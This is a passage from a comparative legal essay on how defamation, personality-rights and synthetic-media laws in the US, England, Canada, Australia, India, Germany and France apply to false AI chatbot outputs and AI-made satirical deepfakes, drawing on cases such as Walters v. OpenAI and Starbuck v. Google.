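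Earlier in the case, according to Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI*, OpenAI suggested a more ambitious version of the argument: that a language model's output is "probabilistic" and can therefore never really be fact. That confuses how a sentence was produced with what it means. Suppose a printing error drops the word "not" from a newspaper's report that a jury found a man not guilty. Nobody chose the accusation, but subscribers will still believe it. The accident helps the newspaper on the question of fault, and the same is true for a developer whose software picks words by probability.

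Some courts may reject the defense altogether. *Google found responsible for AI-generated search results* reports that a Munich court did so when Google argued that users know not to trust AI blindly. In *Suing OpenAI for ChatGPT-Produced Defamation*, a commentary written before the Georgia ruling, Calvert (2025) compared OpenAI's argument to *Hustler*'s defense against Falwell. He warned that if judges accepted OpenAI's argument, no one could win a suit against an AI company that posted enough warnings.

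### Does the defense weaken as models improve?

The disclaimer defense depends on users expecting mistakes, and they expect fewer as the technology improves. OpenAI acknowledged this problem in its 2023 documentation for GPT-4, which Musser and colleagues quote: "Hallucinations can become more dangerous as models become more truthful." Users who get correct answers on familiar subjects start to trust the answers on unfamiliar ones. Much of the specific warning that Riehl received has also disappeared, because many chatbots can now search the web and open links.

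The same brief cites a 2023 study by William H. Walters and Esther Isabelle Wilder, who found invented citations in 55 percent of the outputs they tested from GPT-3.5, the model generation Riehl used, and 18 percent of those from GPT-4. Both models are now old, but the comparison shows how much a user's reasons for doubt can shrink from one version to the next.

Users can have more reason to believe a chatbot's answers even if the model is as ready as ever to guess when it doesn't know. Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000 questions, answers 600 correctly, guesses wrongly on half of the other 400 and declines the rest. It gives 200 false answers, so 25 percent of the answers a user sees are false. Suppose a later model answers 900 correctly, guesses wrongly on half of the other 100 and declines the rest. Now 50 of its 950 answers are false, or about 5 percent, and the user has much better reason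 to believe any particular answer. A court should then find it easier to conclude that a reasonable reader would take an accusation as fact.

Those 50 false answers would also disproportionately concern obscure people, such as a small contractor or a teacher, because a model is most likely to lack the answer to questions about them. These people are the least able to correct the record, and a user is unlikely to know enough about them to notice the mistake.

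Better models should help developers on fault, since fewer errors are some evidence of care, but differences between companies could hurt them. In *Walters*, OpenAI's expert testified without contradiction that every major language model could make such mistakes. A plaintiff could respond with evidence, which Walters did not offer, that a competitor's model invents accusations much less often. The developer might reply that the competitor's model declines many questions that users want answered, but the jury would at least have a comparison to consider.

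### What the Delaware court decided about Google

Another trial judge refused to rule on the disclaimer defense so early in the case. In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Adams (2026) denied Google's motion to dismiss Robby Starbuck's suit on July 24, 2026. On such a motion, a judge assumes the factual allegations are true and asks whether the plaintiff could win if he proved them. Delaware requires only that the plaintiff's case be possible, a lower standard than federal courts apply.

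The suit covers 22 outputs that Google's AI tools allegedly produced between August 14 and October 17, 2025. They include accusations of sexual assault, some involving a minor, and repeated statements that Starbuck took part in the January 6, 2021, riot at the Capitol. In one, he pleads guilty after shooting a man in the leg. Others mention an ex-wife who doesn't exist. Starbuck alleges that the tools also invented sources for these claims. Google does not contend that any of the 22 statements is true.

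Google mainly objected that Starbuck had not identified anyone who received the allegedly false statements. He alleged that his children and colleagues had, and that two strangers had asked him about accusations they got from Google's AI. He also alleged that the AI had "admitted" giving false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google pointed out that he was asking the court to trust this figure from a tool he accused of making things up about him.

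Adams accepted the allegation for now, because rejecting it would have meant drawing an inference in Google's favor. She thought it possible that the tool tracks the users it answers and reported the figure correctly. The number is very weak evidence, because a language model can generate a figure as plausible and exact as 2,843,917 without access to usage records. Any records Google has would be far better evidence, and Starbuck can now request them in discovery, when each side must hand over evidence.

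Google relied heavily on *Walters*. Adams found it of little use because Cason decided the case after discovery, with evidence of which warnings Riehl saw and what he thought. Delaware also requires a plaintiff to show only that a recipient would understand the statement as defamatory, not that anyone believed it. Riehl's doubts, which greatly helped OpenAI, would therefore matter less in Delaware, though what a reasonable reader would think still matters.

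Adams also could not weigh Google's disclaimers, because Starbuck's complaint did not mention them and Google did not attach them to its motion. Google asked her to take judicial notice of them, which means accepting a fact without evidence. She declined because she could not tell what the disclaimers said at the time, how prominent they were, or whether the people who read about Starbuck had seen them.

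The ruling leaves most of the hard questions open. Adams did not decide whether an AI output can be defamatory, because Google assumed for purposes of the motion that it can. She did not choose between Delaware law and the law of Tennessee, where Starbuck lives, because his allegations of emotional distress were enough under either. Starbuck's lawyer conceded that finding the two strangers would probably be a problem later. Adams also noted that Google had cited no case on how a disclaimer affects a claim that a company deliberately produced falsehoods.

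### Finding actual malice in a company

For this motion, both sides agreed that Starbuck is a public figure, so he must eventually prove actual malice. When the defendant is a company, courts look for knowledge or recklessness in the people responsible for the publication. This rule comes from *Sullivan*, where the *New York Times* had articles in its files that contradicted the advertisement at issue. The Supreme Court held that this did not prove that the employees responsible for the advertisement knew it was false. By the same reasoning, a developer does not have actual malice merely because the correct facts are somewhere on its servers or in its training data.

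OpenAI relied on this rule in *Walters*. Nobody at the company had written or reviewed the output or known of it before the lawsuit, and its lawyers added that employees could not feasibly check every answer before users saw it. Walters objected that this would let a company release "a machine that creates lies" with impunity because no person was involved. That is a serious policy objection, but it doesn't show that anyone at OpenAI had the knowledge the rule requires.

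Walters argued that OpenAI acted with actual malice because it knew that ChatGPT invents things. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that he probably trusted its answers "the least of anybody on Earth," and Walters argued that the warnings proved OpenAI knew it was circulating falsehoods. Judge Cason treated the warnings as evidence of care. She was probably right about malice, because a newspaper editor can know that some articles will contain errors without doubting any particular article.

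Starbuck has a better argument because he complained before the 22 outputs appeared. In December 2023 he posted on X that Google's earlier chatbot, Bard, was falsely linking him to a white supremacist, and he tagged the company and its chief executive. A Google employee contacted him the same day. After he posted again in February 2024, she wrote that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. Google's legal department received letters from him on July 31 and August 12, 2025. The first of the 22 outputs appeared two days after the second letter.

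Adams said these letters could lead to actual malice, but only if they identified the false statements and reached the people responsible for the AI's output, and those people could act but did nothing while the tool kept repeating the statements to other users. She had not seen the letters but thought this was possible. Google argued that letters to its lawyers did not put its engineers on notice. Adams replied that running an AI system is a team effort and that discovery could show who was responsible.

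Proving knowledge is difficult because a chatbot may invent a new accusation each time. Engineers who read a letter complaining about a false claim of sexual assault would not know about a shooting that the model had not yet made up, but they would know that the model tended to invent crimes about this man. That knowledge is more specific than Altman's general distrust of ChatGPT but less specific than knowing that one statement is false. Courts have barely considered whether it is enough. A plaintiff's case would be strongest if the letter quoted a statement, an employee checked it and found it false, and the system kept producing it.

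Starbuck also relies on an alleged chatbot answer stating that Google had given it a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Google argues that leading prompts produced this answer. Adams called the theory "sensational" but would not reject it before discovery. She thought the tool might be able to examine its own design and might have described it correctly.

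The confession is much more likely to be another hallucination. Language models often give the answer a question invites, and a model does not learn its makers' motives from its own programming. The same words in a Google employee's email would be excellent evidence, but coming from the chatbot they are mainly a reason to look for such an email. Starbuck will need one, or evidence from the letters, to win on this point.

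Other traditional signs of actual malice also fit software badly. Courts treat an invented source as evidence that a journalist lied, because a person who makes up a source knows it. When a model makes one up, perhaps nobody knows. A refusal to correct the record is more useful evidence, because people make that decision. Calvert predicted that public figures could win only if company officials knew of a specific falsehood and let it recur.

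Musser and colleagues suggest that courts judge a company's design choices before release by the standards for defective products, and its supervision of the system afterward by agency law, which governs when one party is responsible for another's acts. Under this approach, especially reckless choices at either stage could support a finding of actual malice. A court could then look beyond the moment when the chatbot produced the words, but a plaintiff would still have to connect the choice to someone's knowledge that statements were false or serious doubt that they were true.

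### The other US suits

Jeffery Battle sued Microsoft after Bing confused him with a convicted terrorist, but in October 2024 a federal court in Maryland sent the case to private arbitration. An arbitrator's decision would not set a precedent, and the public might never see it. Starbuck's earlier suit against Meta, whose chatbot had also placed him at the Capitol riot, ended without a ruling on these questions. Under the August 2025 settlement, he agreed to advise Meta on political bias in its AI.

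Wolf River Electric's suit against Google may be the better test of the disclaimer defense. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that the company's sales staff noticed canceled contracts in late 2024. Former customers told them they had backed out after Google searches returned a claim that Wolf River had settled a lawsuit by the state attorney general over deceptive sales practices. The government had never sued the company.

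In *Walters*, the false statement had one reader, who was skeptical, and the plaintiff had no losses. That reader had spent an hour and a half questioning a chatbot that had already told him it couldn't open a link. Wolf River says that people who read the false statements about it believed them and took their business elsewhere. They had looked up a contractor on a search engine, as a careful customer would.

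Google moved the case to federal court. *Google's Removal Of AI Defamation Case Untimely, Judge Says* (Mealey's, 2026) reported in January that a federal judge in Minnesota had returned a suit over Google's AI answers, evidently this one, to state court because Google had waited too long to move it. A letter claiming more than $24 million in damages had alerted Google that it could seek a federal court. The judge did not decide whether the answers were defamatory. If the state court treats Wolf River as a private plaintiff, the company can recover for its lost contracts by proving negligence. It would still need evidence of what a reasonably careful company would have done to prevent the error, which Walters failed to provide.

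## Applying the law of England, Canada, Australia and India

Wolf River will need evidence that Google was careless, but in England, Canada, Australia or India it would need neither that evidence nor proof that the AI answer was false. Libel law in all four countries comes from English common law, which presumes that a defamatory statement is false and requires the publisher to prove it true or establish another defense. English, Canadian and Australian judges have also declined to make politicians prove actual malice.

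The comedian's clip of Mayor Ruth Calder taking cash from a man in a paving company's jacket is riskier in London or Toronto than in the United States, because she could win there without evidence of what the comedian was thinking. The outcome would depend almost entirely on what the clip means and which defenses he can prove.

### England and the single meaning

An English judge first decides what the publication means. Even if viewers understood it in several ways, the judge adopts the single meaning that an ordinary reasonable reader would take from it. This reader can read between the lines but doesn't choose the worst meaning when a milder one is available.

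A publisher's intention does not affect the meaning of what it publishes. In *Hulton v Jones* (1910), a barrister named Artemus Jones sued a newspaper over a comic sketch about a churchwarden of that name who was in Dieppe with a woman not his wife. The paper said it had invented the character, but the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, upheld the jury's £1,750 award. By the same reasoning, a publisher could not escape liability by showing that software produced a real person's name by accident.

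The leading case on faked pictures involved Anne Charleston and Ian Smith, who played the married couple Madge and Harold in the Australian soap opera *Neighbours*. The makers of a computer game had put the actors' faces on the nearly naked bodies of models. 5RB's *Charleston & Smith v News Group Newspapers Ltd*, a case summary from a London barristers' chambers, calls the images "digitally manipulated." The *News of the World* printed two of them under the headline "Strewth! What's Harold up to with our Madge?" According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the article explained that the actors were unwitting victims of the game's publishers. The actors still sued the newspaper, alleging that it had suggested they posed for pornography.

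The plaintiffs' best argument was that many people look only at the headline and pictures, but the House of Lords rejected it in March 1995. *Charleston and Another v News Group Newspapers Ltd and Another* quotes Lord Bridge, who found it "quite unacceptable" to base a claim on the headline and photographs alone "because some readers only read headlines." If a publication has one meaning, a court cannot award damages for a different meaning taken by people who read only part of it. Lord Nicholls warned that readers might not notice correcting words placed further down an article.

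*Charleston* helps a satirist whose label is hard to miss, much as the caption helped the magazine in *Byrd*. But the actors had sued the newspaper that exposed the game, so the Lords did not have to decide whether the game itself libeled them.

Later English judges have adapted the ordinary reader standard to social media. In *Stocker v Stocker* (2019), a dispute over a Facebook comment, the UK Supreme Court accepted that people scroll quickly and react to a post without thinking about what it might mean. The D.C. Circuit in *Farah* gave more weight to a reader's view after reflection. A comedian whose only label appears in the last second of a video is therefore worse off under English law than in the D.C. Circuit.

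English courts can still reject a defamation claim when the words are clearly a joke. In 2008 Elton John sued the *Guardian* over a mock diary that made fun of his charity ball, complaining that it accused him of giving little of the money to good causes. The High Court threw out the claim because a reasonable reader would expect a newspaper with such a story to report it seriously. That reasoning would not help someone who posts a realistic clip from an unfamiliar account.

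### Serious harm and honest opinion

Since the Defamation Act 2013, a statement is not defamatory in England and Wales unless its publication has caused, or is likely to cause, serious harm to the claimant's reputation. A business must show serious financial loss. In *Lachaux v Independent Print* (2019), the UK Supreme Court held that a claimant must prove serious harm from the facts, including who saw the statement, and that the gravity of the words is not enough by itself.

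The audience therefore matters at two stages in England. The number of viewers who believed the Calder clip has little influence on its single meaning. But once a judge decides that the clip accuses Calder of bribery, the comedian can argue that his 3,000 followers all knew his act and thought no less of her. The clip emailed to 12 of her donors might meet the serious harm threshold more easily. The false accusation in *Walters*, which reached one skeptical friend, would almost certainly have failed it.

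Section 3 of England's Defamation Act 2013 replaced the common law's fair-comment defense with honest opinion. The defendant must show that the statement was an opinion, that it indicated at least in general terms the basis of the opinion, and that an honest person could have held the opinion based on facts that existed at the time. The defense fails if the claimant shows that the defendant did not hold the opinion.

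Suppose Calder's council really gave the paving company three contracts without competing bids, and the comedian mentions them beside his cartoon of her with a pig's snout. He can defend the cartoon as his opinion that she is too close to the company, without having to convince the judge that the opinion is fair. He can't defend the realistic clip this way because it shows an event, and he would have to prove that the event took place.

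The defense is awkward to apply when a chatbot volunteers its own opinions. If it calls a mayor greedy in answer to a question about her, she could argue that nobody at the developer holds that opinion. A user who agrees with the words and posts them has an easier defense, since he can testify that the opinion is his.

### Canada and the minister who pulled the wings off flies

Canadian law has a defence similar to honest opinion, and its best-known example involves a cartoon. In 1978 the *Victoria Times* printed Bob Bierman's drawing of William Vander Zalm, British Columbia's minister of human resources, grinning at a table as he plucked the wings from a fly, with other wingless flies moving around in front of him. The *Western Canadian Lumber Worker*, a union newspaper, reported in March 1980 that the drawing followed Vander Zalm's statement that young Indigenous people should stay on their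 reserves, away from Vancouver's crime and drugs. He had also promised to deal with welfare recipients who refused to "pick up their shovels."

Vander Zalm won $3,500 at trial, but all five appeal judges held that the cartoon was fair comment, according to *Bierman appeal ruling seen as major victory*, a newspaper report of the decision. Chief Justice Nathan Nemetz wrote that people who accept political office can expect attack and criticism.

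An American court would probably have stopped once it decided that nobody took the drawing literally. Canadian judges treat such a picture as a comment on the person's character, which can still injure a reputation, and ask whether the defendant can justify making it. The Supreme Court of Canada set out the defense in *WIC Radio Ltd. v. Simpson* (2008). The defendant must prove that the comment concerns a matter of public interest, rests on true facts, is recognizable as comment, and is one that some person could honestly express on those facts.

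The plaintiff can then defeat the defense by proving malice, which in Canada means that the defendant's dominant motive was improper, not that the defendant knew the statement was false. In *WIC Radio*, the defendant Rafe Mair, a radio host, had compared an activist who opposed gay-friendly schoolbooks to Hitler and segregationist governors. The trial judge found that Mair felt personal animosity toward her and wanted to harm her reputation, but that malice was not his main reason for speaking, and Mair won.

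The court also said the trial judge in Vander Zalm's case was wrong to ask whether the facts could "fairly" lead to what the cartoon suggested, because that test let a judge decide whether the criticism was proportionate. The proper question is whether anyone could honestly hold the view, however prejudiced or exaggerated. *WIC Radio* accommodates cartoonists and satirists, who exercise "a democratic right to poke fun," if the audience can be expected to see that the comment is tongue-in-cheek and discount it.

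This rule suits an AI-made cartoon well. The test is what some person could honestly believe, so it hardly matters that a model chose the flies and the grin. But Bierman's work was a drawing on an editorial page, and his readers could be expected to know about the minister's remarks. Viewers of a photorealistic video of a minister mistreating animals might think it was real footage, and the defense would then fail because they would not recognize the video as comment.

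The Calder clip has a second problem in Canada. The comedian's comment must be based on some true fact about her dealings with the paving company, either stated in the post or already well known. Even the pig cartoon would be hard to defend if it accused her of corruption without such a basis.

Fair comment would not protect a chatbot's invented criminal record, because whether someone has a conviction is a matter of fact. Ashley MacIsaac, a Cape Breton fiddler, sued Google in the Ontario Superior Court in February 2026 over an AI Overview. He alleged that it falsely described convictions for sexual assault, luring a child over the internet and assault causing bodily harm. The Canadian Press' *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac ends Google defamation lawsuit* (2026) reports that, by his account, the summary also described him as being on the national sex offender registry. Google would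 have had to prove the convictions or find another defense.

The case could have shown how a Canadian court treats a developer's disclaimer when the plaintiff does not have to prove fault. But MacIsaac, who sought $1.5 million, withdrew it in a notice filed on July 29, 2026, according to *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit* (Powless, 2026). Neither report gives his reason. The withdrawal is not evidence that the claim was weak, and it does not settle any point of law.

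### Australia and the song made from Pauline Hanson's voice

The closest precedent for a cloned voice is "Back Door Man," a song built from fragments of speeches by Pauline Hanson, an Australian member of parliament known for her nationalist views. Triple J, the youth network of the Australian Broadcasting Corporation (ABC), began playing it in August 1997. Its creator was a Sydney drag performer who used the name Pauline Pantsdown, according to Green Left's *Appeal rejected in battle of the Paulines* (1998). In the song, Hanson's own voice says that she is homosexual, proud that she is "not natural," a "backdoor man" for the Ku Klux Klan and "a very caring potato."

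Hanson sued for defamation on August 28, and four days later a judge ordered the ABC to stop playing the song until trial. She argued that it portrayed her as, among other things, a prostitute, a Klan associate and a participant in sexual activities with children. The ABC replied that the song was vulgar abuse, that sensible listeners would hear a satirical reference to her conservative politics, and that announcers had introduced it as satire.

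The Queensland Court of Appeal upheld the order in *Australian Broadcasting Corporation v Hanson* (1998). The chief justice thought it "facile" to suggest that an introduction could protect the broadcaster, since a listener might hear the song without it. He also thought a broadcaster could not make grossly defamatory material acceptable by pleading that nobody should take it seriously.

Accompanying words defeated the claim in *Charleston* but not in *Hanson*. In *Charleston*, the newspaper told readers what had actually happened to the actors' faces, in text that stayed on the page with the pictures. In *Hanson*, the radio announcers told listeners what attitude to take, in an introduction that was over before the song began. A strip across the Calder clip reading "PARODY: made with AI, never happened" resembles the newspaper's text in both respects, while a remark in the comedian's opening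 seconds resembles the radio introduction.

*Hanson* is the nearest match for a cloned voice because Hanson's identity was never in doubt and the song rearranged her recognizable words into statements she had never made. The court stressed that the editing seemed "to suggest her actual participation in the final result." A clone can do the same without recordings of the right words, and it removes the clumsy joins, which were among the best evidence that the song was a joke. Triple J's program manager thought it "incredibly obvious" that the song was a cut-up. A satirist using a smooth clone would have a weaker argument than the ABC's, which failed.

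However, the judgment does not explain how an ordinary listener who had just heard Hanson call herself a potato would believe the rest was a confession. Under *Pring*, the song's claims that she was a potato and not human would probably have defeated her case. The chief justice also relied partly on the idea that the song exposed her to "ridicule and contempt." This is close to Learned Hand's reasoning about the jockey in *Burton*, which American law has mostly abandoned. A judge today might also doubt that calling a politician gay harms her reputation, though the suggestion about children would still be serious.

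The ABC wanted the court to dismiss the song as nonsense, which made it hard to defend the song as fair discussion that contributed to public debate. The judges decided that the song was about Hanson's sexuality, which they did not regard as a subject needing such protection. Under *WIC Radio*, a joke can express an opinion, which offers a way to reconcile the ABC's two positions. But the ABC would still have needed to identify the opinion and connect it to something Hanson had done.

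*Hanson* is weaker authority for stopping a broadcast before trial since *Australian Broadcasting Corporation v O'Neill*, in which the High Court of Australia lifted an order against a documentary suggesting that a convicted murderer had also killed other children. *High Court of Australia on public interest in defamation* (Foster, 2006) reported the vote as 4–2. *O'Neill* concerned when judges may restrain speech before trial, not how they should interpret a satirical song, so it does not undermine the *Hanson* court's skepticism about introductions.

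In 2005, largely uniform state and territory laws replaced the 1889 Queensland act on which the ABC relied. Since 2021, most states and territories have adopted amendments that require the plaintiff to prove serious harm, as in England. The current honest-opinion defense covers an opinion on a matter of public interest if it is based on substantially true or otherwise protected material. Calder could prove serious harm if voters believed the clip, and the defense would fail because the clip shows an event rather than expressing an opinion.

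### India between satire and misuse of a likeness

Under Indian law, Calder could bring a civil suit or a criminal complaint for defamation. In a civil suit the defendant has to prove truth or fair comment, but in *R. Rajagopal v. State of Tamil Nadu* (1994) the Supreme Court of India adopted a version of *Sullivan* for officials who sue over their public duties. Criminal defamation is punishable by up to two years in prison. Under the criminal code, an accusation "expressed ironically" may qualify as defamation, so a sarcastic tone is no defense on its own.

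Celebrities who object to AI-generated depictions have often relied instead on personality rights, which let people control the use of their name, face and voice. The Delhi High Court has enforced these rights readily. An order covering Ravi Kishan, an actor and member of parliament, required the removal of AI-generated and obscene content (Thapliyal, *Delhi High Court Protects Actor Ravi Kishan's Personality Rights*, 2026). In October 2026 the court granted similar interim relief to the actor Vijay Deverakonda (Thapliyal, *Delhi High Court Protects Actor Vijay Deverakonda's Personality Rights Against AI Deepfakes*, 2026). An order for the actress Kriti Sanon, reported on November 4, addressed sexually explicit deepfakes and imitations of her voice (Thapliyal, *Delhi High Court Protects Actress Kriti Sanon's Personality Rights Against AI Deepfakes*, 2026).

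Interim orders last only until the court decides the case, but some orders are permanent. Thyagarajan's *Delhi High Court bars misuse of AI deepfakes* describes a permanent ban on deepfakes of the television journalist Rajat Sharma.

None of these orders depends on whether viewers believed the content, so they can help people shown in sexual deepfakes that everyone knows are fake. They also endanger satire, because a good caricature has to use its target's face.

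On August 5, 2026, in a suit by Alakh Pandey, the founder of the education company PhysicsWallah, Justice Anup Jairam Bhambhani said the personality rights Pandey claimed might be overbroad. Srivastava (2026), in *Personality rights cannot be used to stifle freedom of expression, satire*, quotes the judge's concern that such rights could "extinguish an entire genre of expression," including caricature and parody that does not commercially exploit anyone. The judge drew on an earlier Delhi ruling about dolls modeled on the singer Daler Mehndi.

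Bhambhani protected Pandey only against sexually vulgar content, unlicensed commercial use and impersonation, according to The Pioneer's *Delhi HC cautions against personality rights use to snuff out caricature, parody* (2026). Srivastava's account also includes "derogatory" content, a word that could cover most satire. The reports do not describe the material as AI-made, so the order offers only guidance for AI cases.

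Impersonation is the hardest category to apply. Every convincing deepfake copies its subject's face or voice, even under a large parody label, so very little AI satire is safe if impersonation means imitation. The labeled Calder clip is safe if the word means deceiving people about who is speaking. The court scheduled a further hearing for November, IANS reported in *Delhi HC grants interim relief to Physics Wallah founder Pandey* (2026).

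The choice of claim also affects how easily a plaintiff can get content removed before trial. In *Bloomberg v. Zee* (2024), the Supreme Court of India warned judges not to grant early injunctions in defamation suits against the media except in exceptional cases. A plaintiff who pleads personality rights may avoid that warning. The defendants in these suits are often anonymous and not in court to explain that the content is a joke. *When Personality Rights Become Shortcut To Restrain Speech* (Hasan and Sara, 2026) described the Delhi court's wider examination of these suits as still pending in October.

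India also regulates synthetic media directly, through amendments to its Information Technology Rules in force since February 20, 2026. The amendments cover audio, pictures and video that software has made or altered so that they seem authentic, but not text or obvious cartoons. Services that generate such media must label it prominently and, where feasible, embed a lasting identifier in the file. Large social platforms must ask users to declare such media and check their declarations. Platforms generally have three hours to remove unlawful material after a court or government order.

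The rules exempt routine editing but not satire, so the comedian's realistic clip would need the label even if its ending were absurd. As with any label that says only "made with AI", complying with the rules would not decide a lawsuit.

The table shows how each country's law would apply to the 20-second clip, assuming that Calder has never taken a bribe and that nothing in her record suggests she has.

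| Country | Question asked | Burden of proof | Realistic clip, no label | Same clip, "never happened" strip throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England | What single meaning would an ordinary reader take, and did it cause serious harm? | Calder proves meaning and serious harm; the comedian proves truth or honest opinion | Calder wins if she shows serious harm | Comedian probably wins |
| Canada | Is it defamatory, and would the audience recognize a comment based on true facts? | Calder proves defamatory meaning; the comedian proves fair comment; Calder can then prove malice | Calder probably wins | Comedian probably wins if viewers take no accusation from it |
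| Australia | Would an ordinary viewer take a defamatory accusation from it, and, in most states, did it cause serious harm? | Calder proves both; the comedian proves truth or honest opinion | Calder probably wins if she shows serious harm | Comedian probably wins, but *Hanson* adds risk |
| India | Is it defamatory, or does it misuse her likeness rather than lampoon her? | Calder makes an initial case for removal; in defamation the comedian proves truth or fair comment, but she may have to prove recklessness | Removal is likely; damages are less certain | Uncertain while the meaning of impersonation is unsettled |

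## Applying German, French and European human rights law

If an American judge decides that no reasonable viewer would take the clip of Calder as fact, Calder's defamation suit fails. A German judge who reached the same conclusion would still weigh the comedian's freedom of expression against Calder's general right of personality, a constitutional right that covers her honor, image and portrayal in public. The comedian could therefore lose even if nobody believed the video, but he could also win despite viciously insulting her if the insult was about how she runs the city.

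French courts weigh the same interests as German courts, and France also has a criminal offense aimed at undisclosed fakes. The European Court of Human Rights checks whether the 46 member states of the Council of Europe, including the United Kingdom, have struck a fair balance. A politician who sues in Germany or France does not have to prove actual malice.

### How German courts take satire apart

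German judges first ask what an unbiased and sensible audience would understand, then classify the statement as fact or opinion. People must usually tolerate true statements that hurt them, but not false ones. An opinion can be protected even if it is harsh and badly reasoned, though it gets less protection if it rests on false facts. In a case against Google, a Munich regional court explained that a claimant who only wants a statement stopped does not have to show fault (LG München I, 2026). A speaker who damages someone's reputation with a factual claim has to substantiate it.

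The Munich judges also noted that an implied accusation counts only if readers can hardly avoid inferring it. This test is harder for plaintiffs to meet than the one in *Milkovich*, which is whether a reasonable person could conclude that a work implies a fact. A cartoon that only hints at bribery may therefore be less likely to lead to liability in Munich than in Ohio.

Satire fits this scheme badly because much of its literal content is deliberately false. Judges therefore remove the exaggeration to find the work's core message. If the core is an opinion, they ask whether it is mere abuse. If it is a factual claim, they ask whether it is true or otherwise justified. They then separately examine whether the exaggerated form shows contempt for the person or otherwise violates her rights. They judge the form less strictly than the core because distortion is normal in satire.

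Bierman's cartoon of Vander Zalm shows the minister grinning as he pulls the wings off flies. Its core message, that he is cruel to people who depend on him, is an opinion about his policies, and its form is harsh but not degrading. A German court would probably have allowed it, as the Canadian appeal judges did.

Two rulings about the Bavarian politician Franz Josef Strauss show how far satire can go under German law. Both appear in a dissent in *Vereinigung Bildender Künstler v. Austria* (2007), an art case at the European Court of Human Rights. In 1984 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court protected a street-theater performance that had put Strauss, then a candidate for chancellor, on a float with prominent Nazis, because it saw no evidence of a very serious injury to his personality rights. In 1987 it ruled against the publisher of cartoons that showed him as a pig copulating with another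 pig in a judge's robes. The court accepted that the cartoons were art and declined to judge their quality, but it held that the artist had intended to strip Strauss of his dignity and that artistic freedom must yield to dignity.

Nobody believed that Strauss had done what was depicted, so he would have lost under *Falwell*. In Germany, a sexual deepfake of a politician can be unlawful even if it is clearly labeled as parody, so a victim does not have to argue, as George does, that a known fake still makes a factual claim.

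### The chairman on the crumbling T

The German ruling closest to a modern deepfake concerns a photomontage of Ron Sommer, the chairman of Deutsche Telekom. In 2000 the business magazine *Wirtschaftswoche* illustrated a report on the company's troubles with a picture of a man in a suit sitting, unconcerned, on a huge crumbling T in the company's magenta. The head came from a photograph of Sommer and the body was another man's. Sommer's face had also been stretched by about 5 percent.

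Sommer sued, complaining that the alteration made his face longer and paler, with a fleshier chin, and set his head so low on the shoulders that his neck looked short and thick. The magazine admitted only to stretching the face, which it called a technical side effect of making the collage.

Two lower courts granted Sommer an injunction, but the Federal Court of Justice reversed them for reasons familiar in American law. It reasoned that readers could see at once that the picture was a montage, so they would not expect a realistic portrait, and that judges had to assess satire as a whole.

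In BVerfG (2005), order 1 BvR 240/04, the Federal Constitutional Court set that decision aside. Its main objection was that readers could recognize the montage without noticing that the face was distorted. People assume that a photograph shows what someone really looks like, and nothing in this one indicated that it was inaccurate. Caricature is different because people can usually see the distortion. The court reasoned that false information doesn't help readers form an opinion if they cannot identify it as false, so freedom of opinion does not protect it, even in satire. The court considered it irrelevant whether the editor meant well or whether readers found the new face flattering.

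The judges only faulted the balancing and sent the case back without deciding whether the picture was unlawful, although DW's *German Court Limits Photo Manipulation* (2005) reported that it had violated Sommer's rights. The lower courts had not established how far the magazine had changed the face, whether readers could tell, or whether the change was too slight to matter.

Realistic deepfakes are harder to defend under this reasoning, because every part of the picture passes for a photograph. Suppose that in the clip where Calder mails herself to Bermuda, the software also gives her a sallow face and a slurred voice. Viewers can tell from the ending that the scene is invented, but they could still believe that she looks and sounds that way. An American court would probably dismiss her case because of that ending, while a German court could treat the altered face as a separate violation.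 The order dealt only with a photograph, but a voice recording suggests authenticity in much the same way.

Image generators rarely reproduce a face exactly, so a strict reading of the order could threaten all photorealistic satire. But the judges left some room for changes that viewers would notice only by comparing the picture very closely with the original. A visible notice should also help, because the judges objected to *hidden* manipulation. A strip reading "made with AI" shows that the whole picture is synthetic, including the face, whereas the crumbling T gave no sign that the face had been altered.

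Such a notice would not by itself protect the plausible version of the clip. If viewers still understood the clip to mean that Calder accepts bribes, its core message would be a false factual claim, and the comedian would lose before the court considered the use of her face.

### France's offense of publishing an undisclosed fake

The central question under article 226-8 of the French Penal Code is whether the audience knows that a picture is synthetic. The article originally punished publishing a montage of a person's words or image without their consent, unless the montage was obvious or the publisher expressly disclosed it. In the late 1990s the deputy Jean-Luc Warsmann objected, in a written question to the justice minister titled *atteintes à la représentation de la personne*, that the word "montage" did not fit computer images, which are processed rather than assembled.

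Parliament dealt with the problem in a 2024 law on regulating the digital space. Since May 21, 2024, the article has also covered algorithm-generated content that shows a person's image or speech without consent, according to *Deepfake laws around the world*, a legal index kept by the voice-cloning company Resemble AI. The exception still applies if the content is obviously artificial or expressly disclosed as such. The maximum penalty is a year in prison and a €15,000 fine, or two years and €45,000 for publication online. A separate article punishes sexual deepfakes more severely.

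The French bill is awkwardly drafted. As quoted in an amendment at the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, it applied if it was not obvious that an algorithm had generated the content "or" if nobody had expressly mentioned it. Read literally, that would require a comedian to make the fake obvious and also disclose it. The usual reading, that either is enough, makes more sense, because viewers would learn nothing from a notice on an obvious cartoon. A cautious satirist in France would still add the notice.

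The offense does not require a false statement of fact or any harm to reputation. It depends on whether viewers know how the clip was made, not on whether they believe the event happened. If the comedian labeled the realistic bribery clip "made with AI," he would probably satisfy article 226-8 even if some viewers still believed that Calder takes bribes, and she would have to rely on defamation law. An unlabeled video of her rescuing a child from a river could be an offense, although no American court would call it defamatory. Someone who cropped off the comedian's strip and reposted the clip would be publishing an undisclosed fake himself. The article covers pictures and sound, so it does not apply to a chatbot's false written statements.

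The Ministère de la Justice's January 2026 guide for prosecutors, *L'appréhension judiciaire de la lutte contre les manipulations de l'information*, lists article 226-8 among the laws to use against manipulated information. It also lists parts of the 1881 press law, which contains the French offense of defamation. Until 2013 that law also made it a crime to insult the president. France repealed the offense after it lost a case at the European Court of Human Rights over a joke that repeated the president's own words.

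### What the Strasbourg court protects

In February 2008, President Nicolas Sarkozy told a farmer who had refused to shake his hand, "Casse toi pov'con" ("Get lost, you sad prick"). The phrase spread online and became a slogan at demonstrations, according to the Council of Europe's *Eon v. France*. That August, Hervé Eon, a socialist activist, waved a small placard with the same words as Sarkozy's party was about to pass him in Laval. Police stopped him immediately, and a court convicted him of insulting the president and gave him a suspended fine.

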